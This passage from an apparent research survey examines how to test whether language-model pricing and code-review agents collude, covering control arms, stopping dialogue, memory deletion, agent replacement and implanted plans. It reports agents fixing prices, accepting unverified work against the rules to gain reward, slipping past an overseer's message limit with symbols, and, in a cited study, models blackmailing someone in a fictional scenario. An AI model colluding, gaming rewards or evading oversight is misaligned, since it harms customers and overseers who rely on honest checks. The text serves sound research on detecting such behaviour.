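| Messages from another run | Coherent talk about pricing | A partner who can respond |

Suppose, as an invented example, that silent firms settle at 7.0, firms with an empty channel at 7.1, firms whose messages nobody receives at 7.3, firms reading messages from another run at 7.5, and firms in live dialogue at 7.9. A researcher who compared only the silent firms with those in live dialogue would attribute the full increase of 0.9 to dialogue. The controls would show that firms reach 7.3 without receiving any messages, and that only the last 0.4 depends on a partner who can respond. The effects may not simply add up, since a hint may matter more to an agent that also has room to reason.

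An empty channel is an easy control to build, because Agrawal and colleagues' prompt already contains a line for rounds in which no other seller has written. But an agent that keeps writing and never gets an answer may interpret the silence as a refusal, so it may be better to tell the agent that the channel is out of order. Another control avoids this problem by giving the agent equal reasoning without a partner. The program asks the agent for private notes of the same number and length as the messages and puts them in the same place in the prompt.

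Keeping agents' conversation on an irrelevant subject usually requires telling them not to discuss prices, and that instruction may itself introduce the idea of price-fixing. The irrelevant talk may also affect prices. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024), human subjects set prices in two markets, one after the other. When two sellers met only once and could make a binding price agreement in the first market, the share of non-competitive prices in the second rose from 40% to 63%. When the agreement was not binding, prices in the second market were not significantly higher than without communication. Messages between language-model agents are not binding, so the second result is the closer comparison. It offers some support for using irrelevant talk as a control. However, the subjects could only exchange price proposals in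 a fixed format, and free conversation might build more goodwill.

Messages from another run can still coordinate prices. If both firms read the same old conversation containing a proposal to charge 7.5, they can both adopt that price without communicating with each other. The two firms should therefore receive messages from different runs. Old or shuffled messages may also contradict the price history in the prompt, and this contradiction, rather than the lack of a partner, may cause an agent to price badly. Matching messages by round and price level reduces this problem, but a fall in profit at an unchanged average price would suggest that it remains.

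Neither Wu and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues report any of these arms. Their comparisons measure the total effect of adding dialogue, which a company needs to know before it connects its pricing agent to a competitor's. They do not show how much of that effect came from agreements.

### Whether messages change the listener's action

Research on emergent communication, which studies artificial agents that develop their own signals, has dealt with a similar problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simple two-player games with a communication channel. In some cases, an agent's messages revealed what it would do next but had no effect on the other agent. The paper distinguishes "positive signalling", where messages carry information about the sender, from "positive listening", where messages change what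 the receiver does.

Accurate price announcements are evidence only of signalling. In the double auction, the model writes a seller's ask and message in the same answer, so the two would tend to match even if no other seller read the message. A reply of "I agree" also doesn't prove that the seller who sent it took the message into account.

An experimenter can test whether an agent responds to a message by keeping the history in its prompt fixed, changing only the message, and asking for a price many times under each version. If the average is 7.6 after a promise to raise prices and 7.1 after a remark about the weather, the promise raised the agent's price by 0.5 relative to the remark. If the averages are the same, the choice of message did not affect the agent's average price. This test measures the immediate response to a message, while the control arms capture effects that build up over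 a whole run.

### Human laboratory markets

Economists have long compared markets with and without communication among human subjects. In *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2023) used machine learning to separate explicit attempts to fix prices from indirect ones in the free chat of a laboratory market. Penalties for cartels led subjects to write fewer explicit messages and more indirect ones. The indirect messages did not raise prices and may have lowered them.

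This makes the GPT-4 duopoly look a little odd. Its firms began with vague proposals to explore different prices, and their prices started to rise soon afterwards. Perhaps GPT-4 infers more from a vague proposal than people do. The wording of the prompt or the extra writing may also have contributed to the rise, and the control arms could test this.

Agrawal and colleagues tested a rough counterpart to the penalties. In one arm, they warned sellers that being caught colluding by an overseer would lose them their licences. Once the overseer, another model, gave its highest collusion score, the program limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers kept communicating with symbols such as "~" and "↓", or with the word "wait". The mean trade price was $86.24, slightly below the $87.71 for sellers with no channel. The warning and the message limit may both have contributed, but the experiment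 cannot separate their effects because both were in the same arm.

### High prices without dialogue

Firms that cannot talk to each other still read the price history and their instructions, so background knowledge may not be the reason they settle at 7. They try the whole range, undercut each other and then settle, as one would expect from agents that learn from the price history, like the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues. A model that already knew how duopolies work might behave the same way.

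Models may also have background knowledge about collusion without colluding. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs without dialogue, the sellers' reasoning showed some cooperative intentions, but their high asking prices did not last.

A silent agent's first price is more informative than the price it settles at, because the agent chooses its first price before there is any history. If fresh agents open well above the competitive price, the cause must be the prompt or the model. Han and colleagues set the opening prices themselves, so their silent runs do not provide this evidence.

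## Stopping the dialogue partway through a run

An experimenter can test whether dialogue only raises prices or also keeps them high by letting two firms talk until their prices have risen and then closing the channel. If prices stay high, the firms did not need to keep talking to sustain them.

### The stop at round 400

Wu and colleagues tried this with their GPT-4 duopoly. They reused the record of the first 400 rounds, including the dialogue, from a run in which the firms talked. From that branch point, the round at which a recorded run resumes under changed conditions, the firms set prices for another 200 rounds without exchanging messages. In the original run, where dialogue continued, prices rose to about 8, the cartel price. In the branched run, they settled between 7 and 8. Wu and colleagues consider this similar to their runs without dialogue, where prices settled near 7, and conclude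 that the collusion and the higher prices "truly stem from agent communication".

The original run is a good comparison because both versions share their first 400 rounds, so whatever this pair learned in those rounds is the same in both. But the model's answers are partly random, so two continuations of the same history would differ even if nothing had changed. Wu and colleagues show only one price curve for stopping the dialogue, although they made five runs per setting.

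Their conclusion also goes further than the result supports. "Between 7 and 8" could mean close to the silent price or close to the cartel price, and the paper gives no average for the last 200 rounds. Silent firms reach 7, so dialogue isn't needed for the first half of the rise from the competitive price of 6 to the cartel price. Stopping the dialogue supports a narrower claim, that continued dialogue added something to this pair's price between rounds 400 and 600.

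A year earlier, Han and colleagues also stopped the dialogue partway through, again with one listed run, to find out why prices fluctuate more when firms talk. They took a run in which the firms could talk, saved it at round 400, and continued it both with and without the channel. The price curves immediately became smoother and settled without the channel, while the firms that could still talk kept trying small changes and the price crept upwards. Closing the channel therefore seems to have stopped the price from rising rather than made it fall.

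In the 2024 test, the dialogue may also have stopped before the pair had settled. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule ends a run after 200 unbroken rounds of collusion. If they applied it here, a run still going when the dialogue stopped at round 400 had not yet reached 200 such rounds.

### What the firms could still read

Closing a channel does not remove what earlier dialogue left in the prompt. In Wu and colleagues' printed prompts, a firm choosing its price sees the current round's conversation, the price history and its own previous strategies, but not conversations from earlier rounds. So when the dialogue was stopped, the pricing prompt already excluded the old messages, but it still included the price history and the firm's previous strategies.

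The price history covers the previous 400 rounds. The printed prompts give no limit for the strategy notes, but Han and colleagues kept up to 20, one for every 20 rounds, so their notes also went back 400 rounds. The table assumes that the price history and the notes both go back 400 rounds.

| Part of the pricing prompt | Last round before the stop | Last round of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Current round only | None |
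| Rounds shown in full | 20 rounds with dialogue | 20 rounds without dialogue |
| Averages of older rounds | All from rounds with dialogue | About half from rounds with dialogue |
| Strategy notes | All from rounds with dialogue | About half from rounds with dialogue |

The 200-round test was too short to clear the talking period from the firms' 400-round memory, which would have taken until about round 800. Even then, some influence could remain, because each firm reads its earlier strategies before writing a new one and can copy a plan to hold the price near 8 from one note to the next.

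Neither study describes telling the firms that the channel had closed. After the stop, the firms could no longer talk but still had their records from when they could. The test therefore shows how far those records alone can sustain a price, which differs from the effect of dialogue as a whole.

### The retained share

The result of a stop is easier to interpret as a share of the extra price that dialogue had brought:

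retained share = (price after the stop − silent price) / (talking price − silent price).

The talking price comes from the continuation in which dialogue goes on, and the silent price comes from runs that never had a channel. Both are measured over the same rounds as the price after the stop. If the talking price is 8, the silent price is 7 and the price after the stop is 7.5, the retained share is (7.5 − 7)/(8 − 7) = 0.5. Wu and colleagues' description fits any share between 0 and 1.

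| After the stop | Retained share | Likely meaning | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls to the silent level | 0 | The extra price depended on continued dialogue | The change in the prompt disrupted the agents |
| Price falls part of the way | Between 0 and 1 | The records hold up some of the extra price | A slow fall is still under way, or some runs fell completely and others not at all |
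| Price does not fall | 1 | The firms can hold the price without dialogue | The agents are repeating their last price |

A retained share of 0 does not necessarily mean competition has returned. In the GPT-4 duopoly, it means a price of 7, still halfway to the cartel price. In the auctions of Agrawal and colleagues, where silent sellers soon gave up their high asking prices, it would mean that competition had returned.

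The retained share can also hide whether the price fell. Suppose a pair charges 7.5 at the branch point, then climbs to 8 if dialogue continues but stays at 7.5 if dialogue stops. Its retained share is 0.5, the same as for a pair that had already reached 8 and dropped to 7.5 after the stop. Only the second pair needed dialogue to sustain the price it had reached, so an experimenter should report the price at the branch point together with the share. The share is also unreliable when the talking and silent prices are close. If they differ by only 0.1, a change of 0.05 in the price after the stop changes the share by 0.5.

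Two controls help with the alternative explanations in the table. Collecting messages after the stop without delivering them limits the disruption. The program can also force one firm to undercut the other for a single round, to test whether a steady price is mere repetition. If the rival keeps charging its old price, it may simply be repeating itself. If it cuts its price and then both firms return to the high one, this looks more like a pair defending a common price.

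### How long the silent period should last

Wu and colleagues' silent firms took about 400 rounds to settle, so 200 rounds may be too few for a pair to settle at a new price after its dialogue is stopped. Suppose the price is 8 when the dialogue stops and its distance from 7 halves every 200 rounds. The price will be 7.5 after 200 rounds, 7.25 after 400 and 7.06 after 800. An experimenter who ends the run after 200 rounds can't distinguish this pair from one that will keep charging 7.5. Han and colleagues' prices did level off after the dialogue stopped, which counts against a steady decline in that run, but the old records were still in the prompt and may have held the price in place.

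An exploratory test by Cahyono suggests that this matters. In his game, two agents each check a different piece of code for bugs, and each may accept the other's check only after receiving the complete log of that check. The logs are too long for the 200-character channel between the agents, so neither agent should accept, but a reward favours acceptance. An episode counts as collusive when both accept. Cahyono stopped the reward and let pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents remember only their last two or last five episodes. The pairs kept colluding only while some rewarded episodes remained in memory. New episodes of unrewarded collusion did not sustain the behaviour.

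The test covers only five saved histories from one model and removes a reward rather than a communication channel, so its result is only suggestive. It is still a good reason to continue a run after the dialogue stops until the agents' memory no longer includes the rounds in which they talked. In the GPT-4 duopoly this takes 400 silent rounds, and another 400 would allow for the time that silent firms need to settle.

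### Persistence in human markets

Even if the price did not fall after the dialogue stopped, the dialogue could still have raised it. Once two firms have charged 8 for many rounds, each has some reason to expect the other to continue, so keeping that price can be more profitable than undercutting. Silent firms in the same market might be just as able to sustain a price of 8 but never reach it, because neither can propose it.

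A similar effect occurs in people. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let subjects in repeated laboratory markets chat during the early periods. According to a review by Hinloopen and colleagues, this raised prices in later periods, when the subjects could no longer communicate. An experimenter who looked only for a price drop when the chat ended, and saw none, might have concluded that the chat had no effect.

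Hinloopen and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Chowdhury and Crede, in which the effect of earlier explicit collusion disappeared when subjects got new partners after the opportunity to collude had ended. Similarly, in Hinloopen and colleagues' own experiment, binding price agreements in one market did not significantly raise prices in a second market when subjects faced a different rival there. After communication ends, subjects therefore seem to retain an expectation about a particular rival more than a general taste for high prices.

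This suggests another arm for experiments with language-model agents. After the dialogue stops, the experimenter would pair each firm with one from a different run that also had dialogue. If prices stay high only between the original partners, they probably depend on what each firm has learned about the other. If prices also stay high between new partners, each firm's own notes may be enough to sustain them. The experimenter would have to decide whether to tell the firms about the change, since their price histories describe their former rivals.

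Outside the laboratory, there are more reasons for prices to stay high after a cartel ends. Hinloopen and colleagues mention long-term contracts, and that courts may calculate damages from the difference between prices during and after the cartel, which gives its members a motive not to cut prices. Simulated firms have no contracts or courts unless the experimenter adds them. But they can learn to coordinate on a price or come to expect a price war if they undercut, which the review also lists as reasons. Closing a channel after prices have risen may therefore leave customers paying the higher price, even if dialogue caused the rise.

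### Announced and unannounced stops

An agent may react differently to a missing message when it knows why the message is missing. Cahyono's main experiment again removes the reward, and compares doing so with and without an announcement. He saved 15 histories per model at the point where collusion had formed, then continued each under different conditions. One arm dropped all mention of the reward after each verdict. Another did the same but opened every episode with a notice that rewards were "no longer paid".

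| Episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, no notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the retained share is calculated from acceptance rates instead of prices, with the never-rewarded pairs as the baseline, it is about 0.7 after the notice for GPT-6-Luna and close to 1 for the other two models. Even the effect on GPT-6-Luna is uncertain, since collusion was lower with the notice in only 8 of the 15 histories. The unannounced stop had also left an instruction to maximise reward in the prompt. In a further arm, Cahyono kept the notice but removed that instruction, and GPT-6-Luna still colluded in 59% of episodes.

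These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because he continued only the pairs that began to collude within ten rewarded episodes. Slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. A pricing experiment that closes the channel only in runs that have reached the cartel price would have the same bias.

It is hard to say whether closing a channel would have a similar effect to removing a reward. Closing a channel takes away a means of coordination but, unlike removing a reward, leaves the reason to collude, the extra profit, in place. High prices might therefore last at least as well, but two firms that cannot communicate have no easy way to repair a misunderstanding. A single experimental price cut could set off a price war that a message would have prevented.

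An unannounced stop can look like a refusal to talk if it leaves an empty line where the messages used to be. If the program deletes that line and every other mention of the channel, as the printed prompts of the GPT-4 studies would allow, the agent may not be able to tell that anything has changed. An announcement avoids this ambiguity but can suggest that somebody disapproves of the conversation, so it should state only that the channel is closed and that the other firm has received the same notice.

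### The arms of a sound test

A fuller version of the 2024 test would save runs in which the agents have been talking, continue each one more than once under each of several conditions, and add runs that start without dialogue.

| Arm | First period | Second period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue throughout | Dialogue | Dialogue | Gives the talking price for the same rounds |
| Unannounced stop | Dialogue | No dialogue or mention of it | Tests whether the price needs further messages |
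| Announced stop | Dialogue | No dialogue, with a neutral notice | Measures the effect of knowing that the channel is closed |
| Stop with deletion | Dialogue | No dialogue, old messages and notes removed | Tests whether stored text holds up the price |
| Late opening | Silence | Dialogue | Tests whether dialogue raises a settled price |
| Silence throughout | Silence | Silence | Gives the silent price for the same rounds |

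The two stops without deletion should keep the agents' old messages and notes wherever the original prompt included them. In Wu and colleagues' market, deletion would affect only the notes, because the pricing prompt never contained old messages. Deletion could make a large difference for agents that keep their whole conversation, as Cahyono's do, and his models varied widely in how much they depended on that conversation.

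Nobody seems to have tried opening a communication channel partway through a run in the GPT-4 duopoly, but Han and colleagues introduced strategy notes that way, running two firms for 100 rounds without the notes and then for 500 rounds with them. Researchers could similarly open the channel at round 400, when silent firms have usually settled on prices near 7.

A stop and a late opening together separate the effect of past dialogue from that of present dialogue. Suppose, again as an invented example, that prices end at 7 with silence throughout, 8 with dialogue throughout, 7.5 after an unannounced stop and 7.8 after a late opening. Present dialogue then adds 0.8 for firms that had not talked before and 0.5 for firms that had. Past dialogue adds 0.5 for firms that are now silent, but only 0.2 for firms that can still talk or have just begun to. In this example, dialogue would have a lasting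 effect on prices, but firms that started talking 400 rounds late could reach almost the same price as firms that talked throughout.

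## Replaying a recorded history with one part changed

Wu and colleagues resumed a recorded run to test the effect of one change, ending the dialogue. An experimenter can reuse the same record to test other changes, such as deleting old messages, rewriting an agent's notes or replacing one of the agents. All these versions share the same past, so differences between them can't come from how the agents began to collude.

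### Saving a run and resuming it

At the branch point, the program saves the model and market settings and everything that will go into the agents' later prompts, including the instructions, price history, notes and messages. It then resumes the run several times. A control arm changes nothing, and each other arm changes one component. The experimenter repeats this for many histories and compares the arms within each history before averaging.

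Suppose three pairs of firms charge 7.9, 7.5 and 7.1 in the control arm, and 7.7, 7.3 and 6.9 after a deletion. Prices vary more between pairs than between arms, so a comparison between separate groups of runs could easily miss the effect. Comparing each history with its own edited version shows that all three prices fell by 0.2.

The control arm should be a new continuation of the unchanged history, because even an exact replay doesn't always reproduce what happened next. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 536 recorded failures by teams of agents working on web tasks. Each run was rebuilt up to the failure by feeding back the stored model and tool responses, and the agents then continued live. The model ran at a temperature of 0 and every rebuilt step matched the record, but the same failure recurred in only 80.78% of replays, compared with 67.97% of complete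 reruns. The model's continuations varied, and so did outside services. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one. A judge model decided whether two failures were the same and missed some matches, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

One control continuation per history is therefore not enough. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares coding agents that resume with and without a saved checkpoint, notes that individual pairs can show opposite effects. Its protocol repeats unstable comparisons and keeps the contradictory results, since discarding them would make the effect look more consistent than it is. The program must restore the environment as well as the prompts. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for social simulations, does this by applying the stored actions to the environment and adding them to the agents' memories, step by step, until it reaches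 the branch point.

Experimenters use recordings in three ways, which differ in how much stays live.

| Use | Taken from the recording | Live after the branch point | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a whole history | Everything up to the branch point, except the changed part | Both agents | Does the changed part keep collusion going? |
| Editing an agent's notes | Everything except the notes | The agent with the edited notes | Do the notes affect its price? |
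| Recorded partner | The past and the partner's later moves | One agent | How does it act when its partner can't react? |

### Deleting parts of the agents' memory

Cahyono made the most extensive use of whole-history replay, with 45 saved histories and 1,325 runs. He took his game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). In it, two agents check code and judge each other's checks. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict on its partner's work is correct and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. The rules forbid an agent from accepting its partner's work without seeing the complete log, but doing so usually earns the most points. By Cahyono's account, Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, and it began either with an explicit agreement in the chat or with one agent privately relaxing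 the rule about logs.

Cahyono saved a pair's history as soon as both agents had accepted in two episodes. By then, the agents' memories held the chat, the reasons given with each verdict and each agent's private reflections. He stopped the reward without telling the agents, deleted one kind of record from both memories, and counted the later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Deleted from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
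|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping the whole memory ended collusion in every history, so the agents needed their records to keep colluding. GPT-6-Luna also stopped colluding when only the past chat was removed, while DeepSeek continued whichever single part was removed.

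These figures can't be divided into shares of responsibility, because the separate drops can add up to more than the starting rate. For GPT-6-Luna, which started at 78%, deleting the chat lowered collusion by 78 percentage points and deleting the verdict reasons lowered it by 52. Deleting the reflections alone lowered it by only 12 points. But deleting the verdict reasons left collusion at 26%, and deleting the reflections as well brought it down to 3%, so the reflections apparently mattered more once the verdict reasons were missing.

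DeepSeek's figures are hard to interpret because they are so close to 100%. If several records can each sustain collusion, deleting one will leave the rate near 100% even if that record influenced the agents. Cahyono would have needed to delete two parts together, or find conditions under which DeepSeek colluded less often, to detect partial effects.

Deleting the past chat also differs from closing the channel, because the agents could still exchange messages in each new episode. In an exploratory test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono kept the reward but let no messages through. Agents that had been colluding then accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts. GPT-6-Luna therefore seems to have needed both the old chat and a current summary to accept. This is not very surprising, since an agent that receives no message has no evidence on which to accept.

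He repeated most of the arms with GPT-6-Luna on a database search task, using five histories. Deleting the chat ended collusion here too, in all 25 episodes. After the end of the reward was announced, collusion continued in only 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% in the code task. The second task therefore gives some support to the finding that the chat matters to this model's collusion, but not to the finding that collusion persists after the announcement.

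Cahyono resumed only histories in which collusion had already formed, so his experimental arms show what sustains collusion but not what starts it. Studying how it starts would require branching runs from earlier points, including runs in which collusion never formed.

### Why an agreement can survive without the chat

The 45% for Gemini combines two groups with very different collusion rates. Five of its 15 histories began with an explicit agreement, according to a judge model that read the chats. After the chat was gone, these pairs still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, or 96%. The ten pairs without an explicit agreement colluded in 11 of 50, or 22%. Wiping the whole memory ended collusion in both groups.

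An agreement can survive the removal of the chat in which it was made, because agents may restate it elsewhere. In one chat, a Gemini agent suggested "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". When such an agent later explains a verdict, it can write that the two accept reasonable summaries because the logs don't fit, and that sentence stays in its memory after the chat is gone. A pair that never stated its practice may have only the old exchanges, in which both sides treated summaries as good enough.

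Cahyono also suggests that the verdict reasons may have preserved the agreements, but he didn't test this by deleting chat and reasons together in Gemini. He also didn't assign pairs to make agreements, so whatever led five of them to agree openly may have made those pairs more persistent too.

Pricing agents' strategy notes could preserve an agreement in the same way, so an experimenter who deletes old dialogue should search the remaining records for traces of the agreement and add an arm that deletes those traces too.

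### Testing whether agents merely repeat themselves

Agents might keep colluding only because they copy what they did before. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that language models tend to imitate their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, and that this tendency grows with context length. Deleting an agent's memory removes these examples along with any agreement or lesson in the text, so a fall in collusion could result from losing either.

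To test whether the agents were only copying their past verdicts, Cahyono started them from records of refusal. He cut each history just before the first episode in which both agents accepted, which left an average of 5.5 rejections for GPT-6-Luna, 8.3 for Gemini and 2.1 for DeepSeek. He then told the agents that a summary was now enough. Of their 90 first verdicts, 88 were acceptances, whereas agents that were only copying would have kept rejecting. Fresh agents under the same rule also accepted nearly all the time.

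This rules out copying strong enough to override a new instruction, but not a weaker habit of copying, because the agents received a notice that gave them a reason to change and the pairs in the memory experiment received no such notice. The control is especially weak for DeepSeek because its records of rejection are short.

Two other results are also evidence against simple repetition. When Cahyono announced that complete logs could now pass through the channel and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In his test with shortened memories, GPT-6-Luna pairs that remembered only two episodes stopped colluding at once, although both agents had accepted in the more recent one and would have continued if they were copying their latest verdict.

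Penalties alone had little effect. With the reward still in place, Cahyono deducted 10 points for each acceptance without a complete log. When the deduction came without an explanation, collusion continued in 66% of GPT-6-Luna's episodes, 100% of DeepSeek's and 98% of Gemini's. When an audit message explained the violation, the rates fell to 19%, 82% and 86%. DeepSeek and Gemini may have continued out of habit, or because they judged that accepting was still the better choice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

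### Replacing one of the agents

Wiping only one agent's memory in effect replaces it with a newcomer. Cahyono did this without telling either agent, and the newcomer kept its predecessor's name. After the reward had stopped, the remaining agents still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no episode counted as collusive. A researcher who measured only joint acceptance would have missed that the remaining agents were still breaking the rule. In another arm, Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent about the replacement, and its rate stayed at 73%.

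When the reward continued, the pairs often began to collude again within five episodes. This happened in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two newcomers. For Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Every DeepSeek pair colluded again in both conditions, so no difference between them could appear. Even when the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

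Much of the difference could arise without the experienced agents teaching the newcomers to collude. An episode is collusive only if both agents accept, and in a mixed pair one of them already does, so only the newcomer has to learn from the reward. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of verdicts when paired with an experienced agent and 31% when paired with another newcomer, but this difference was not consistent across histories. The evidence that experienced agents influenced newcomers is better for Gemini, whose newcomers accepted in 49% of verdicts when paired with an experienced agent and 22% when paired with another newcomer.

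Pricing agents might behave differently after a replacement. In Cahyono's code task, an agent loses nothing by accepting alone, because its points depend on whether each verdict is correct, not on whether the two verdicts match. In the linear market of Han and colleagues, a firm that keeps charging 8 while a newcomer charges 6.5 loses a quarter of its profit, so it has a strong reason to stop. Cahyono's market pilots could not settle the question because their fresh agents didn't price competitively.

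### Implanting a plan when there is no channel

The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues studied had no channel for communicating with each other, but the plans in their notes sometimes mentioned price wars. To test whether such concerns affected prices or merely accompanied them, the researchers reset a recorded run, replaced an agent's notes and asked it for a new price. They call this method implantation.

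Fish and colleagues split the plans from their 42 runs into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of these mentioned a price war, and 221 of the 239 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They chose three, including "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They then reset each run to the start of each round from 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with one of the three sentences and erased that agent's insights. This gave 3,024 new prices (3 sentences × 42 runs × 2 agents × 12 rounds).

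The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original prices in the same rounds, or about 0.09 on the collusion index. A second set of implants, which used four sentences about undercutting the competitor, lowered the price by 0.038.

| Prompt in the original run | After a price-war sentence | After an undercutting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against undermining profitability | +0.020 | −0.050 |
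| Mentions that a lower price sells more | +0.058 | −0.025 |
| Both prompts together | +0.039 | −0.038 |

Each sentence affected agents more when their instructions encouraged the opposite behavior. Fish and colleagues think that the warning about profitability already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when their plans don't say so. This would explain why adding the thought changes their prices less.

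Taken alone, the first result could have another cause. The researchers removed the old plan and insights when they added a sentence, a limitation they acknowledge. They also recorded the original runs in December 2023 and January 2024 but made the implants in September and October 2024. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers, so a change there in between could also have shifted the prices.

The undercutting implants help with this problem because they involved the same deletions in the same months. Suppose that the deletions and any change in the model together shift the price by x. The price-war sentences then account for 0.039 − x, and the undercutting sentences for −0.038 − x. The difference is 0.077, or about 0.17 on the index, whatever the value of x. The content of the notes therefore affected the price. To measure the two effects separately, the researchers would have needed two more arms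 from the same months, one with unchanged notes and one with a neutral sentence in place of the plan.

The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions and price history were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that an agent's written reasoning can raise its price without any dialogue. In the original runs, though, the model based its plans on its instructions, the price history and its background knowledge. The plans are therefore one way those factors affect the price, rather than an independent cause.

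It is less clear how much the worry about price wars contributed to the high prices in the original runs. Fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a price war. The implant experiment also measured only the next price, so it can't show whether the effect would grow or disappear once the competitor responded.

The reasons a model writes down may have little influence on its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario. They regenerated the models' reasoning 100 times from each sentence onwards and found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts also usually had small, unstable effects, while sentences the model generated itself at that point had larger ones. Fish and colleagues inserted sentences from other runs,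 so their results may understate the effect of a concern that the agent generates itself. They could test this by having the agent write its plan many times from the same history and comparing the prices that follow plans with and without a concern about price wars.

### When an edited record looks unnatural

An agent may behave differently because its record looks wrong. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' past answers and asked the models whether they had written it. When the inserted text opposed a preference the model had consistently expressed, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of edit. It never disowned an answer it had written.

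Asking agents whether they noticed an edit is not a sufficient check. When Wang and colleagues invented a complete earlier answer for Claude Opus 4.5, the model returned to its original preference without identifying the edit in 28% of cases. A pricing agent could also ignore an implanted plan that doesn't resemble its usual ones, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that plans have no effect.

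Deletions can leave traces too. If the reasons for an agent's verdict refer to deleted messages, the gap may make the agent more cautious. The experimenter can measure this disturbance with a sham edit, such as deleting an irrelevant passage of the same length or rewording a note without changing its meaning. If prices change in the sham-edit arm, part of the effect in the other arms probably comes from the editing itself.

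### Playing against a recorded partner

In the third use of a recording, one agent is live and the program supplies the moves its partner made in the original run. This isolates the live agent's response to a change, because the recorded partner can't react. Suppose closing the channel lowers a live agent's price by 0.5 when its partner is also live, but by only 0.2 when the partner's moves are recorded. The agent's own response would then account for 0.2, and the other 0.3 would come from the two agents reacting to each other.

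A recorded partner can't react to the live agent, so the situation soon becomes unrealistic. If the partner always charges the cartel price, the agent can profit from undercutting it in every round without provoking a price war. After a few rounds the agent may learn that undercutting is safe, which would make it look more competitive than it would be against a live rival. Recorded messages may also contradict what the agent has done, for example by thanking it for keeping its price high just after a price cut. A recorded partner is therefore most useful for one round or a few.

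An experiment with repeated two-player games shows how much of an effect can be lost when actions have no consequences. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small open models exchange one-sentence messages before each move and measured how often agents switched actions between rounds. In live play, messages reduced switching by 73.5 percentage points for Granite and 83.2 points for Qwen.

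They then replayed recorded games, changing only the latest message and keeping all earlier moves. Compared with having no current message, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by about 13 points in Qwen. In Granite it had almost no effect, and if anything slightly increased switching. Replaying a game is a stricter control than using a recorded partner, because it also fixes the agent's own past moves. But the agents had been communicating in the recorded games, so removing the latest message did not undo the effects of earlier ones, and an experimenter who saw only the replay would have concluded that messages hardly mattered to Granite.

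Lorè and colleagues also found that a message's effect depended on the history before it. They compared a selfish message, which put the sender first, with one that stressed mutual benefit. In Gemma, expected switching was about 12 points higher with the selfish message if the partner had just chosen one action, and about 24 points lower if the partner had chosen the other. A pricing experiment that always branches at the same point, such as just after a price rise, could therefore find an effect that runs in the opposite direction in other situations.

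A scripted partner is a compromise between a recorded partner and a live one. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests a model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against four scripted partners and, in separate runs, against another live model. Two of the scripts always make the same move, one chooses at random, and the fourth, tit-for-tat, copies the model's previous move. In a pricing market, a script could match the live agent's last price whenever that agent undercuts it. The live agent would then face retaliation, and the experimenter would know exactly how the script reacts in every arm.

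## Comparing default prompts with instructed prompts

Agents may also collude because something in their instructions suggests it. An experimenter who doesn't know which sentence is responsible can test this by adding a sentence instead of deleting one. Some runs use the default prompt, which neither asks for nor forbids cooperation. Others use an instructed prompt, which is the same text plus a sentence that asks for, encourages or forbids cooperation. If the default prompt already worked like a hidden instruction to cooperate, adding an open one should change behaviour little, so a large change means the default prompt wasn't having the same effect.

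This reasoning rules out a hidden instruction as strong as the open one, but not a weaker hint, because the open instruction could still add to the hint's effect.

### Three sets of instructions in the number-guessing game

Wu and colleagues used this design in their number-guessing game, in which all 24 agents win if they choose the same number. Low variance in the agents' choices is therefore a sign of coordination.

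| Prompt | Added to the discussion prompt | Added before the choice | Variance of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Discuss anything; no need to follow others' ideas | Nothing | Fell gradually with more discussion |
| Cooperative | Discuss anything and cooperate with each other | "You must cooperate with other players" | 0 after one round of discussion |
| Uncooperative | Apparently the same as the default | "You don't like to cooperate with other players" | Much larger than the default |

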